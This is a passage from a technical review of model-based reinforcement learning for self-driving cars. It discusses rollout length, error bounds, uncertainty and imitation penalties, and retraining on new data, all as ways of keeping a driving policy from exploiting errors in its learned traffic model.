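Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, developed the best-known method of this kind. A *branched rollout* starts from a state that occurred in the real environment, not from the beginning of a task. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the transition model to all the real data collected so far.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the results to the data.
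3. Draw many real states at random and run the current policy from each one for $k$ steps in the model.
4. Update the policy and its value estimate on the predicted steps.

A computer could, for example, start a rollout three seconds into a recorded merge and let the policy drive from there. Thousands of short rollouts from different moments would cover the whole manoeuvre, although each predicts only a small part of it. Richard Sutton's 1990 method, Dyna, corresponds to rollouts of a single step.

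Janner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the policy's real return $J(\pi)$ from its return $J_{\text{branch}}(\pi)$ under this scheme. After some rearrangement it reads

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\big[\gamma^k H^2 \epsilon_\pi + 2H\epsilon_\pi + kH(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\big],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the average total variation distance between real and predicted outcomes on the data. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the policy that collected the data.

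The $\gamma^k$ term represents the error from starting in states that the old policy reached. It shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the current policy has more time to create its own situations. The term with $k$ as a factor represents errors that accumulate in the model. One extra step lowers the $\gamma^k$ term by at most $H\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the accumulated error by at least $2H\epsilon_\pi$, so every extra step loosens the bound. Choosing $k$ to make the bound as tight as possible therefore gives $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all.

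Janner and colleagues point out that this is too pessimistic. The bound assumes that the model's error rises steeply as soon as the policy changes. When they trained models on one policy's data and tested them on later policies, the error did rise, but more slowly the more data the model had. They therefore replace $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$ with the model's error under the current policy, $\epsilon_{m'}$:

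$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\big[\gamma^k H^2 \epsilon_\pi + kH\epsilon_{m'}\big].$$

Adding a step now tightens the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, the best length is 11 steps for a model error of 0.09, 69 steps for 0.05 and 230 steps for 0.01. If the model error is 0.1 or more, the best length is again zero. So the theory favours short rollouts only when the model error is slightly smaller than the policy shift. The bound is also very loose. At 230 steps, it allows a discrepancy of about 660 when the highest possible return is 100.

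The case for short rollouts therefore rests mainly on experiments. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop for up to 1,000 steps. The best schedule raised the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies even though the model was still fairly accurate, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Janner and colleagues found little sign of exploitation with short rollouts. The policy's returns in the model and in the real task were closely correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return.

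These results depend on collecting new data in step 2. Each round of data corrects the model in the states the current policy visits and provides new starting states there. With a fixed set of recordings, human drivers remain the data-collecting policy, so the policy shift can keep growing throughout training. Every rollout also starts from a situation a human driver reached. A policy that forces its way into short gaps soon leaves the region where short rollouts are reliable.

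### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

Developers can also shorten the effective horizon itself. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the horizon for judging a policy, $H_{\text{eval}}$, from the horizon for finding it in the model, $H$. They show that with probability at least $1-p$ the loss compared with the best policy is no more than

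$$R_{\max}\Big[(H_{\text{eval}} - H) + 2H^2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n}\ln\tfrac{2|S||A||\Pi_H|}{p}}\,\Big].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each state-action pair, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_H|$ is the number of policies that could be best under some transition model. The difference $H_{\text{eval}} - H$ is the loss from planning over the shorter horizon $H$, and the rest of the bound comes from errors in the model. More data reduce the loss from model error, so the best planning horizon gets longer.

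This result is related to the problem of selecting among 100 plans because a longer horizon can increase the number of candidate policies. If only the immediate reward counts, the best policy is the same under every transition model, barring ties. At a long horizon, many policies can be best depending on how traffic behaves, including at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when there are ten states and two actions. Errors in the model can then make many more policies rank first.

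Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, judging the final policies with γ = 0.99. As the planning discount rose, the chosen policy's score in the model kept improving, but its real score first improved and then fell. With more data, the best planning discount moved closer to 0.99. The experiments support the trend the bound predicts more than its numerical values. Even in these tiny problems, using the bound to choose the horizon would require roughly a million observations of every combination of state and action to justify 100 steps.

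In a merge, a short horizon leads to worse decisions however accurate the model is, because the danger may lie several seconds ahead. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study which features of the rewards and transitions limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are decision problems defined by states, actions, transitions and rewards.) Keeping a safe distance on a quiet motorway probably has such features, because a mistake shows within a second or two and the ego car can still correct it. In a merge, the car has far fewer ways to recover once it has committed to a gap.

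### A horizon within which the model is safe

The 2026 safe-horizon theorem turns the link between model error and horizon into a formula. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* first sets a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies where the better one leads by more than ε in the real environment and trails by more than ε in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 1 equals the highest reward available in a single step. No such pair exists, in any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most

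$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where δ is the largest one-step error, in total variation distance, over all states and actions.

The proof needs only the simulation lemma in its tight form, which limits the error in any policy's return to some amount $B$. To reverse a lead of more than ε into a deficit of more than ε, the errors in the two returns must add up to more than 2ε. Each is at most $B$, so this can't happen if $B$ is no larger than ε. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for the horizon gives the formula. Some typical values, in steps, are:

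| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 11 | 32.6 | 101 |
| 10 | 37.4 | 105.6 | 321.8 |

For ε = 1, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with a worst-case error δ of 1 per cent is then safe for 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds at ten decisions a second. To be safe for 80 steps, the length of the merge, the model needs a worst-case error of about 0.016 per cent. Doubling the horizon requires cutting the error to roughly a quarter.

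The limit applies to the effective horizon, not the rollout length, so cutting rollouts after 11 steps doesn't satisfy it if a value estimate then adds the rewards of the next 100 steps. The policy has to discount the future with γ = 0.91, which leaves a crash five seconds ahead with less than 1 per cent of its weight.

The right tolerance ε depends on the reward. With rewards from −1 to 1, the theorem rules out only reversals larger than 2ε. In CorrectionPlanner, a perfect rollout scores 2 points more than a collision, so with ε = 1 a model could satisfy the guarantee and still rank crashing above merging cleanly. To exclude reversals larger than 0.2, ε must be 0.1, which requires a δ of about 0.000016 for a horizon of 80 steps.

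It is very hard to show that a traffic model meets such a standard. Since δ is a maximum, a single situation in which the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome raises it to 1, and that situation may not appear in the recordings. Even for a recorded situation, we usually see only what one driver did once, whereas δ compares probabilities. If half of all drivers would brake in a given scene, estimating that share to within 0.00016 would take about ten million repetitions of the scene.

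A model that fails this test may still be good enough. The theorem is tight because of an artificial example in which the model confuses the safe action with the risky one at every step. Real traffic models make less systematic mistakes, and traffic corrects many of them. The safe horizon reflects only what developers can guarantee from δ alone, which is very little for driving.

### What happens when researchers vary the length

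*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested rollout length directly in a driving task. Its world model compresses a front camera image, laser scanner distances and the car's own speed and steering into a latent state, and predicts how that state changes. The policy drives on a curved multi-lane road in the MetaDrive simulator, with about 30 other vehicles per kilometre. The "real" data also come from MetaDrive, so the experiment measures how well the world model imitates another simulator, not human traffic.

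The method uses branched rollouts with a value estimate at the cut-off. The discount stays at 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100 steps whatever the rollout length. The researchers varied the length from 0 to 20 steps and also tested versions with parts of the method removed:

| Rollout length | Training setup | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real data only | −2.6 |
| 1 | Predicted data only | 167.3 |
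| 1 | Real and predicted data | 226.2 |
| 5 | Predicted data only | 347.5 |
| 5 | Real and predicted data, one reward per value target | 331.6 |
| 5 | Real and predicted data, full method | 371.4 |
| 20 | Real and predicted data, full method | 285.6 |

Performance peaked with five-step rollouts and was 23 per cent lower at 20 steps. The value estimates were highest at 20 steps, even though the policy drove worse there. This pattern fits a policy that relies on the model's errors, but Li and colleagues did not compare two policies in both environments, as a strict test of exploitation would require.

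They also ran the model from 512 recorded states, repeating the recorded actions, and found that the average error in the predicted reward rose from 0.86 at the first step to 3.70 at the fifth. The model predicted too many large penalties, such as those for collisions, whereas world models that make pedestrians vanish are too optimistic. The high value estimates at 20 steps must therefore come from something other than a general shortage of simulated crashes.

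The value estimate covers the steps after a rollout ends, so short-sightedness explains little of the poor results with short rollouts. Rollout length also sets the amount of training data in this method. The policy trains on $k$ predicted steps for every real one, so five-step rollouts provide five times as much simulated experience as one-step rollouts. With no rollouts, the car learned to stand still to avoid collision penalties.

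Real data make up only one part in 21 at 20 steps, which may contribute to the decline there. But the smaller share of real data is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because removing the real data entirely at five steps reduced performance by only 24 points, while going from five to 20 steps reduced it by 86. The figures include no measure of variation between training runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

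Five steps is not a general recommendation. Each decision in this experiment lasts 20 simulation frames, so the step count is hard to compare with that of a policy that decides ten times a second. The resulting driver was also far from safe, with 1.56 collisions per kilometre on a longer road.

Longer rollouts helped in the Interstate 80 experiments, which seems to contradict this result. But Henaff and colleagues summed the cost over $T$ predicted steps and used no value estimate for what followed, so the rollout length was also the horizon. If $T$ covers only one second, the cost doesn't include a gap that closes after three, and the only way to include it is to lengthen the rollout. In *Dreamer-SAC*, the value estimate gives even a policy trained on one-step rollouts some information about later rewards.

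Their uncertainty penalty also made long rollouts less risky. Longer rollouts made the penalty more effective, because an action that at first leads only slightly away from the recorded situations may later lead much further away. Without the penalty, the policies failed even at their best rollout length. Longer rollouts can thus help when they let training account for later consequences and something else limits exploitation of the model. When a value estimate already accounts for those consequences, the extra steps mainly add model error.

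### The cost of stopping too early

Using a value estimate carries its own risk. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied training from a fixed dataset, with $k$-step rollouts that start from recorded states, in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Some states are so far from the data that no policy can reach them before step $k$, the final step. Training uses the estimated value of such a state to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the estimate itself, because no rollout continues from there.

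Suppose one-second rollouts start from recorded motorway scenes, and the policy can get the ego car to within a few centimetres of a lorry only at the tenth and last step. The true value of that position may be close to −1, but the value network has never learned it and might output 0.9. Training then makes the policy take the step leading there more often. The crash would come at step 11, which no rollout contains. Bootstrapping also spreads the false value back to earlier states.

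This can happen even if the traffic model is perfect. Sims and colleagues showed this with simulated robots by replacing the learned model with the true physics and changing nothing else. The leading method, MOBILE, lost more than 80 per cent of its score on five of nine datasets. On one dataset for a walking robot, its score fell from 87.7 to 7.2. The score barely changed on two datasets, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong.

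They attribute the paradox to the penalties these methods place on uncertain predictions. With a learned model, uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where the edge states also lie, so the penalty happened to keep the policy away from them. With the true physics there is no uncertainty and therefore no penalty, and the values grew without limit. Errors in the predicted rewards don't explain these values, which would have required rewards of around 100 million, when the actual rewards stayed below 10.

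A smaller experiment confirmed the cause. The policy had to move a point across a plane in tasks of 30 steps, and it trained on rollouts of ten steps with perfect predictions. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed as it began to head for the edge states. When the researchers supplied the correct values for only those states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states encountered in training, the policy learned the task.

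These correct values aren't available in practice, so Sims and colleagues train several value networks and use the lowest of their estimates as the target. The estimates are similar for states the networks have been trained on but differ for edge states, so taking the lowest gives edge states low values. In simulations with the true physics, this raised the score on the walking dataset from 7.2 to 101.2.

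A driving system is exposed to this problem if it combines a fixed set of recordings, short rollouts and a value estimate at the cut-off. Dreamer-SAC is less exposed because its policy keeps collecting data in the simulator, and those data eventually include what happens after an overvalued last step. A method that only adds up the rewards within a rollout avoids false values at the cut-off, but it ignores everything that happens afterwards.

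### Stopping when the model becomes unreliable

A fixed rollout length does not account for how much the difficulty of prediction varies along a road. A model may predict steady car-following well for ten seconds but a contested merge for only one. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead chooses a planning horizon for each state. Its method learns to estimate the model error that will accumulate from a state onwards, much as a value network estimates future reward, by combining the error at the present step with the estimate for the next state. Planning stops sooner where the expected total is high. In the paper's experiments, policies learned more efficiently than with the comparison methods.

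*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) uses the model's uncertainty to set the length of branched rollouts. Each rollout stops before leaving the region of states where the model's uncertainty is low enough. For this region, the paper proves a guarantee of the same form as the one from Janner and colleagues: if the policy's return in the model improves by more than a certain amount $C$, its real return improves too. A larger region allows longer rollouts, but $C$ depends on the worst error anywhere in the region, so the guarantee may weaken.

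The stopping rule should respond to epistemic uncertainty and not to the ordinary randomness of dense traffic, for the same reason as the penalty on Interstate 80. It would still miss errors where the model's uncertainty is low. The model that predicted drivers would yield 90 per cent of the time instead of 50 had been trained on hundreds of merges, so its uncertainty would have been low and the rollout would have continued.

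Adaptive stopping may also end a rollout too early. In a merge, the model's uncertainty is likely to rise just as the ego car and the rear car compete for the gap, before the reward reflects the outcome. The return then depends on a value estimate for an unfamiliar state, where Sims and colleagues found the largest errors. If that estimate is too high, the policy can increase its return by steering into situations that stop the simulation. A cautious value estimate would remove this incentive, but it could also teach the policy to avoid merges that are merely hard to predict. Li and colleagues list adaptive rollout length as future work for Dreamer-SAC, so their experiment doesn't show which of these effects would dominate in traffic.

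## What limits exploitation during training?

Shorter rollouts give a policy less opportunity to exploit the traffic model's errors, but they don't remove those errors. Developers can also lower the reward where the model is uncertain, keep the policy close to human driving, correct the model with new data, or vary the simulated traffic. These remedies address different errors, and only new data can correct a mistake in the recordings.

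### Charging the policy for uncertainty

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Suppose four traffic models predict the distance between the ego car and the car behind it one second after a merge. They predict 2.0, 4.5, 6.0 and 7.5 metres for a merge into a short gap, and 14.9, 15.0, 15.1 and 15.2 metres for a long one. The predictions differ by up to 5.5 metres for the short gap and 0.3 metres for the long one. Few recorded drivers enter such short gaps, so the models have little training data for them and their predictions can differ widely.

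Suppose also that the average predicted reward is 0.9 for the short gap and 0.7 for the long one. If the policy pays 0.1 for every metre of disagreement, the short gap is worth 0.35 and the long one 0.67, and training now favours the long gap. Researchers call this approach pessimism. In general the policy trains on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty.

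Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive this form from an exact expression for the error in the return. Take a rollout in the model and replace its predicted steps with real ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the return by the difference between the value of the predicted next state and the value of the real one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a one-step error of δ in total variation distance can change that value by at most $H\delta$, where $H$ is the effective horizon. A penalty with $\lambda = \gamma H$ therefore covers the whole error, as long as $u$ is never smaller than δ. The policy $\hat\pi$ that does best under the penalty then satisfies

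$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\big[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big],$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the rollouts of $\pi$ in the model. The factor of 2 appears because the model may already underrate a good policy before the penalty lowers its score further. For human driving, which the recordings cover well, this sum should be small, so the trained policy should drive almost as well as the recorded humans or better.

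The theoretical penalty is too large to use. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a model error of 1 per cent subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the full reward for a perfect step. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose λ. They also cannot compute a $u$ that never understates the error. Each network in their ensemble predicts an average next state and a standard deviation, and they use the largest standard deviation as $u$.

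MOPO's penalty includes the ordinary randomness of traffic, so it can be large even when the models agree. If all four traffic models predict that half of drivers brake and half hold their speed, their predictions are identical, but MOPO still penalizes the policy for the wide spread of outcomes that each model predicts. The dropout penalty of Henaff and colleagues largely leaves out this randomness.

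*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and colleagues, does use disagreement, with a hard limit. If $f_i(s,a)$ is the next state predicted by model $i$, the disagreement is

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

When it exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where every step has a reward of −κ. With a threshold of one metre, the merge into the short gap leads straight to HALT. If κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 100, which outweighs any reward for progress along the road. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, because it lets the policy pass through an uncertain situation and return to a familiar one. This matters in driving because a merge is often uncertain for only a second or two.

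MOReL's guarantee also requires an accurate model within the permitted region. If the starting scenes match reality and rewards run from −1 to 1, a policy's score can exceed its real return by at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, where α is the largest one-step error in that region. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this bound is 198, nearly the full 200-point range of possible returns (−100 to 100). Lowering the bound to about 2 requires an α of 0.0001.

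The reward for the end state also has to be chosen carefully. When a rollout reaches an unfamiliar situation, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends it in a state with zero reward instead of a large penalty. This deters a policy that expects positive reward from continuing. But if the driving reward can be negative, a car about to receive −1 for crashing would do better by steering into an unfamiliar situation to end the rollout.

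### Pessimism in driving

MOPO outscored the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 simulated robot datasets. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that much longer rollouts with larger penalties typically improve such methods, consistent with the results on Interstate 80. The driving results are less encouraging than those on simulated robots.

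In *Marrying Motion Forecasting and Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Pande and Wu split the transition model into two parts, as in the merge example. An ensemble predicts the ego car's motion, and a forecasting network predicts the other vehicles' motion from their past positions and laser scans. They rewarded the policy for speed and staying on the route, and penalised it for collisions and for uncertainty in each part of the model. They trained on 60,000 steps of driving by CARLA's built-in autopilot, with some random noise in its actions, and used five-step rollouts.

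The policy completed 24 of 25 drives along a straight, empty road, but only 4 of 25 with a turn and 1 of 25 on a straight road with other cars. It took turns too fast and ended up in the oncoming lane, and it didn't stop behind other vehicles. Pande and Wu blame the short rollouts. Training starts from recorded scenes in which the car ahead is a safe distance away, so a five-step rollout rarely reaches a collision, and the value estimate doesn't reflect the danger either.

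Pande and Wu penalize uncertain traffic by adding up the predicted standard deviations of all nearby vehicles. In a given scene this sum is the same whether the ego car brakes or accelerates, so the penalty can influence that choice only through later scenes, and five steps leave little time for that. They suggest adjusting the penalty's weight, among other changes. They also report one success beyond imitation. The policy sometimes learned to brake when drifting off the road, which the autopilot never did in the data.

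Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues account for the randomness of traffic in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving* (2023). Their method, first published as *UMBRELLA* (2021), simulates possible plans before each decision and favours those with high predicted returns. The traffic model generates several futures for each plan, such as one where the rear driver yields and one where she doesn't. A pessimistic variant scores each plan by its worst predicted future. This protects against bad outcomes that the model includes in its predictions, while MOReL protects against situations the model hasn't learned to predict.

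Other driving methods combine penalties with shorter rollouts. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) trains several automated cars to cooperate in mixed traffic. It subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward and ends rollouts when the uncertainty gets too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also bases the cut-off on the model's uncertainty, and reports faster learning and better driving than an existing model-based method.

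### When all the models are wrong together

An ensemble can reveal only errors that differ between its members. Suppose the prediction of model $i$ is the true value plus a shared error $b$ and an individual error $e_i$. The difference between the predictions of models $i$ and $j$ is then $e_i - e_j$. The shared error cancels out, so the penalty doesn't depend on $b$, however large it is.

The merge with the hidden headlight signal produces such an error. Every model trained on the 500 recorded merges learns a yielding rate close to 90 per cent, but a policy that always merges would meet a rate of 50 per cent. If each model trains on its own random resample of the data, the estimates typically vary by only 1.3 percentage points. Ten times as many recordings would reduce the variation to 0.4 points but leave the estimates close to 90 per cent.

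Choosing the most accurate models doesn't remove an error that comes from the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains 128 networks from independent random starting weights and keeps those that predict best on data held back from training, which removes networks that learned badly. But in the merge example the held-back data contain the same 90 per cent, so the models that reproduce the error most precisely would score best.

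The shortage of recorded crashes, the subject of *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, can have the same effect. Several world models trained on the same recordings may all predict that a pedestrian will get out of the way. Their disagreement depends on how each network extrapolates beyond its data, and networks of the same design may extrapolate alike. *Revisiting Design Choices* found that even successful penalties can assign high certainty to situations far from the data. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a manoeuvre is safe.

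### Staying close to human driving

Another way to avoid unfamiliar situations is to penalise the policy for driving differently from people. A network first learns to imitate the recorded drivers, which gives a cloned policy $\pi_h$. Reinforcement learning then maximises

$$\hat J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

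The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. For a single decision the best policy has a simple form,

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_h(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\beta},$$

so the predicted reward shifts probability between actions that humans already choose, and an action that the cloned policy never takes remains impossible.

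In the merge example the cloned policy merges half the time. In the model, merging is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.3, but on the road merging is worth 0 to a policy that can't see the headlights. With β = 0.1 the policy merges 99 per cent of the time and earns almost nothing on the road. With β = 1 it merges 62 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.11. The penalty limits the damage, but even the cloned policy earns only 0.15, half of what it would earn by always waiting. The human drivers merged as often as the cloned policy but earned 0.55, because they could see the headlights and use them to judge when to merge.

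The penalty also limits improvement. Suppose a manoeuvre really is better than the alternative by 0.5, but humans choose it only 1 per cent of the time. With β = 1, training raises its probability to only 1.6 per cent. A smaller β would allow more improvement but also more exploitation, because the formula raises a manoeuvre's probability by the same amount whether its advantage is real or only predicted.

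Similar actions don't guarantee similar situations either, as Yu and colleagues point out about methods that restrict the policy's actions but consider only recorded states. Over the 80 steps of a merge, small permitted deviations can add up and take the ego car somewhere no recorded driver went. The cloned policy was also trained on little data from such situations, so staying close to it offers less protection there.

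Yu and colleagues compared their method with BRAC-v, which adds a penalty for leaving the data-collecting policy to reinforcement learning without a transition model. The comparison therefore changes more than the penalty. In these simulated robot tasks a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100:

| Robot and source of the data | Cloned policy | Imitation penalty (BRAC-v) | Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) |
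|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, one partly trained policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, one partly trained policy | 29.0 | 32.3 | 28.0 |
| Walker, many stages of training | 11.3 | 0.8 | 39.0 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 11.8 | 0.9 | 67.5 |
| Hopper, expert and weaker policies | 111.9 | 0.8 | 23.7 |

MOPO did best with varied data and worse with data from a single policy. Yu and colleagues suspect that single-policy data contain too few different actions to train a good model. Recorded human driving is probably closer to single-policy data, since people rarely try anything unusual on a motorway. In the last row, plain imitation of mostly competent behaviour beat both methods by a wide margin, and the same could happen in driving.

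The disadvantage of staying close to the data was clearest when the task changed. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to train policies that were rewarded for both running and jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017, while the best method with an imitation penalty reached 1,070.

CorrectionPlanner, a recent driving system, uses such a penalty, but the penalty's effect is unknown because the published comparison doesn't include a version without it. Rahmani and colleagues describe MILE, which learns a compressed world model and a policy together from recorded demonstrations of urban driving. UMBRELLA starts its search for plans from a cloned policy, and the quality of that policy limits how well the system can drive.

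### Correcting the model with new data

When a policy that exploits an optimistic error drives in real traffic, the results contradict the model's prediction. Suppose developers put the policy that always merges on the road and add its merges to the 500 recorded human ones. The policy merges regardless of the headlight signal, so only half of the rear drivers yield. The model's estimate of the chance of yielding falls from 90 per cent towards 50, and once it drops below 65 per cent, waiting becomes the better choice.

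If the model gives all data equal weight, this takes about 830 new merges, around 415 of them in front of drivers who don't yield. Giving recent data more weight would speed up the correction, but the policy would still have to make the mistake before the model could learn from it.

*Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used this loop with the CARLA simulator in place of the real world. Its world model takes a schematic overhead view, with the true positions of vehicles and the states of traffic lights, and predicts in compressed form how the scene will develop. The policy, called the planner, learns from imagined drives of 15 steps and an estimate of the value of what follows. It then drives in CARLA to collect new training data for the world model.

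Half of the training samples come from the ends of drives in CARLA. A drive ends when the car collides, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than eight metres from its route, stands still for over 50 seconds or reaches its destination. Li and colleagues reason that early endings result from errors in the world model or from the planner's exploration, and that both are especially useful for training. For example, if the model predicts a clean merge but the car crashes in CARLA, training on the crash gives the model an example it lacked.

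After three days of training on a single graphics processor, the planner achieved a driving score of 83.8 on 390 short test routes, compared with 57.5 for a version that learned directly in CARLA without a world model. It also had about a seventh as many collisions with other vehicles. On CARLA's long official routes it completed 98.6 per cent of the distance, but violations reduced its driving score to 56.8. These results show that a planner can learn well in a model that receives new data, but Li and colleagues did not test a version with a frozen world model, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

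On a public road, safety would again be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. Think2Drive keeps its latest 300,000 steps for training, or just over eight hours of driving at ten decisions a second, but the useful part is largely crashes and other violations. A safety driver could prevent the crashes by taking over, but then no one would learn whether the other driver would have braked in time. CARLA can also produce any of its 39 types of difficult situation on demand, while a test car has to wait for them. And data from CARLA correct the model only to match CARLA's programmed drivers, not human ones.

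The loop is also much better at correcting optimistic errors than pessimistic ones, because the policy avoids merges that the model wrongly predicts will fail. This may be one reason the world model in Dreamer-SAC predicted too many collisions even though its policy kept collecting data, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

*InDRiVE* (2025) counters this by turning the ensemble penalty into a reward. During an initial stage in CARLA, the policy receives a higher reward where the models disagree, which leads it into situations the models haven't learned. The later driving policy avoids collisions more reliably in unfamiliar towns for the same amount of experience. On a public road, this reward would send a car towards the situations whose outcomes its developers could least predict.

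### Varying the traffic

If developers can't find out which traffic model is right, they can train a policy to cope with several. Suppose three models predict that 50, 70 and 90 per cent of rear drivers yield. Merging is then worth 0, 0.4 or 0.8, and waiting is worth 0.3. A policy that trains with a randomly chosen model in each rollout learns to merge, because the average is 0.4. Worst-case training instead looks for the policy with the best result in its least favourable model,

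$$\max_\pi \min_m J_m(\pi),$$

where $J_m$ is the return in model $m$. That policy waits. If the true figure is 50 per cent, waiting avoids a loss of 0.3 per encounter, but if it is 90 per cent, the policy gives up 0.5.

Random variation is more useful when the policy can identify what kind of driver it has met. For example, the policy might drift towards the lane marking and observe whether the car behind slows before deciding whether to change lanes. Training with only one kind of driver gives it no incentive to learn this test. The variation must also include drivers who refuse to yield. If simulated drivers differed in speed and reaction time but all eventually yielded, the policy would still learn to push in. Varying the drivers also does not address flaws in generated images, which comma.ai counters with an information bottleneck in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*.

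Adversarial training goes further by choosing the other drivers' movements to make driving harder for the ego car. Without limits on those movements, it produces a car that won't merge. In the example, waiting had a value of 0.3 only because the ego car could take a later gap. If an adversary can close every gap, each merge has a worst case of −1, and the best option is to stand at the end of the slip road. A large uncertainty penalty can have the same effect in busy traffic, where the models' predictions differ somewhat for every gap. Developers can restrict the adversary to movements that real drivers sometimes make, but they have to use the same recordings to estimate which movements those are.

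The pessimistic variant of UMBRELLA showed some of this behaviour. On recorded motorway traffic, it changed lanes less often than the standard version, and cars behind ran into it. Those cars were replaying their recorded movements and couldn't brake for it, so the test exaggerated the danger. The pessimistic variant did better than the standard version in situations unlike the training data.

A planner can also become too cautious without a pessimistic objective. In Think2Drive, keeping a safe distance works when the car ahead brakes suddenly, but merging into fast traffic requires the planner to move in among other vehicles. Li and colleagues found that planners could get stuck with the first skill, which is easier to learn. They therefore began training with simple driving tasks, and partway through they reset the planner's weights to random values while keeping the world model. Removing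 either step hurt performance more than any other change they tested.

The simulated traffic was deliberately aggressive at junctions. In one scenario, the planner had to turn into a stream of cars that were 15 to 25 metres apart, travelled at 12 to 20 metres per second and never made room. It succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts. Because the reward favours progress, the planner learns from this traffic to accelerate into tight gaps, which may be the wrong behaviour on roads where drivers do make room.

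### What each remedy can detect

The four remedies rely on different assumptions:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it can detect from recordings alone | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | Models disagree where they are wrong | Situations with too little data for the models to agree | Errors that all the models share |
| Imitation penalty | Human actions are safe for a policy that sees less than a human | Actions that recorded drivers rarely chose | Wrong predictions about common actions |
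| New data from the policy | Developers can let the policy make mistakes safely | Nothing until the policy drives | Good actions that the policy never tries |
| Varied traffic | Real drivers fall within the simulated range | Policies whose success depends on one model | Behaviour that none of the models includes |

Neither the uncertainty penalty nor the imitation penalty discourages the merge with the hidden signal, because the models make similar predictions and merging is common. Varied traffic helps only if the developers include a model in which drivers yield much less often, and the recorded positions would give them no reason to. New data would reveal the error after a few dozen merges if the developers examined those merges separately from the old recordings.

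Combining remedies is technically simple. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a framework that can combine MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early stopping and other methods' training rules, although it covers reinforcement learning in general, not driving. The recent driving studies mostly compare their own combination of remedies with other systems, so their results don't show which remedy produced a gain.

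The closest to a direct comparison in traffic is still the 2019 work on Interstate 80, where policies trained to imitate whole recorded drives succeeded almost as often as policies trained with a driving cost and an uncertainty penalty. The test used log replay, in which other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego car does, so it doesn't show which remedy would work better when other drivers can choose whether to let the ego car in.

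## How are the model and the policy checked against real traffic?

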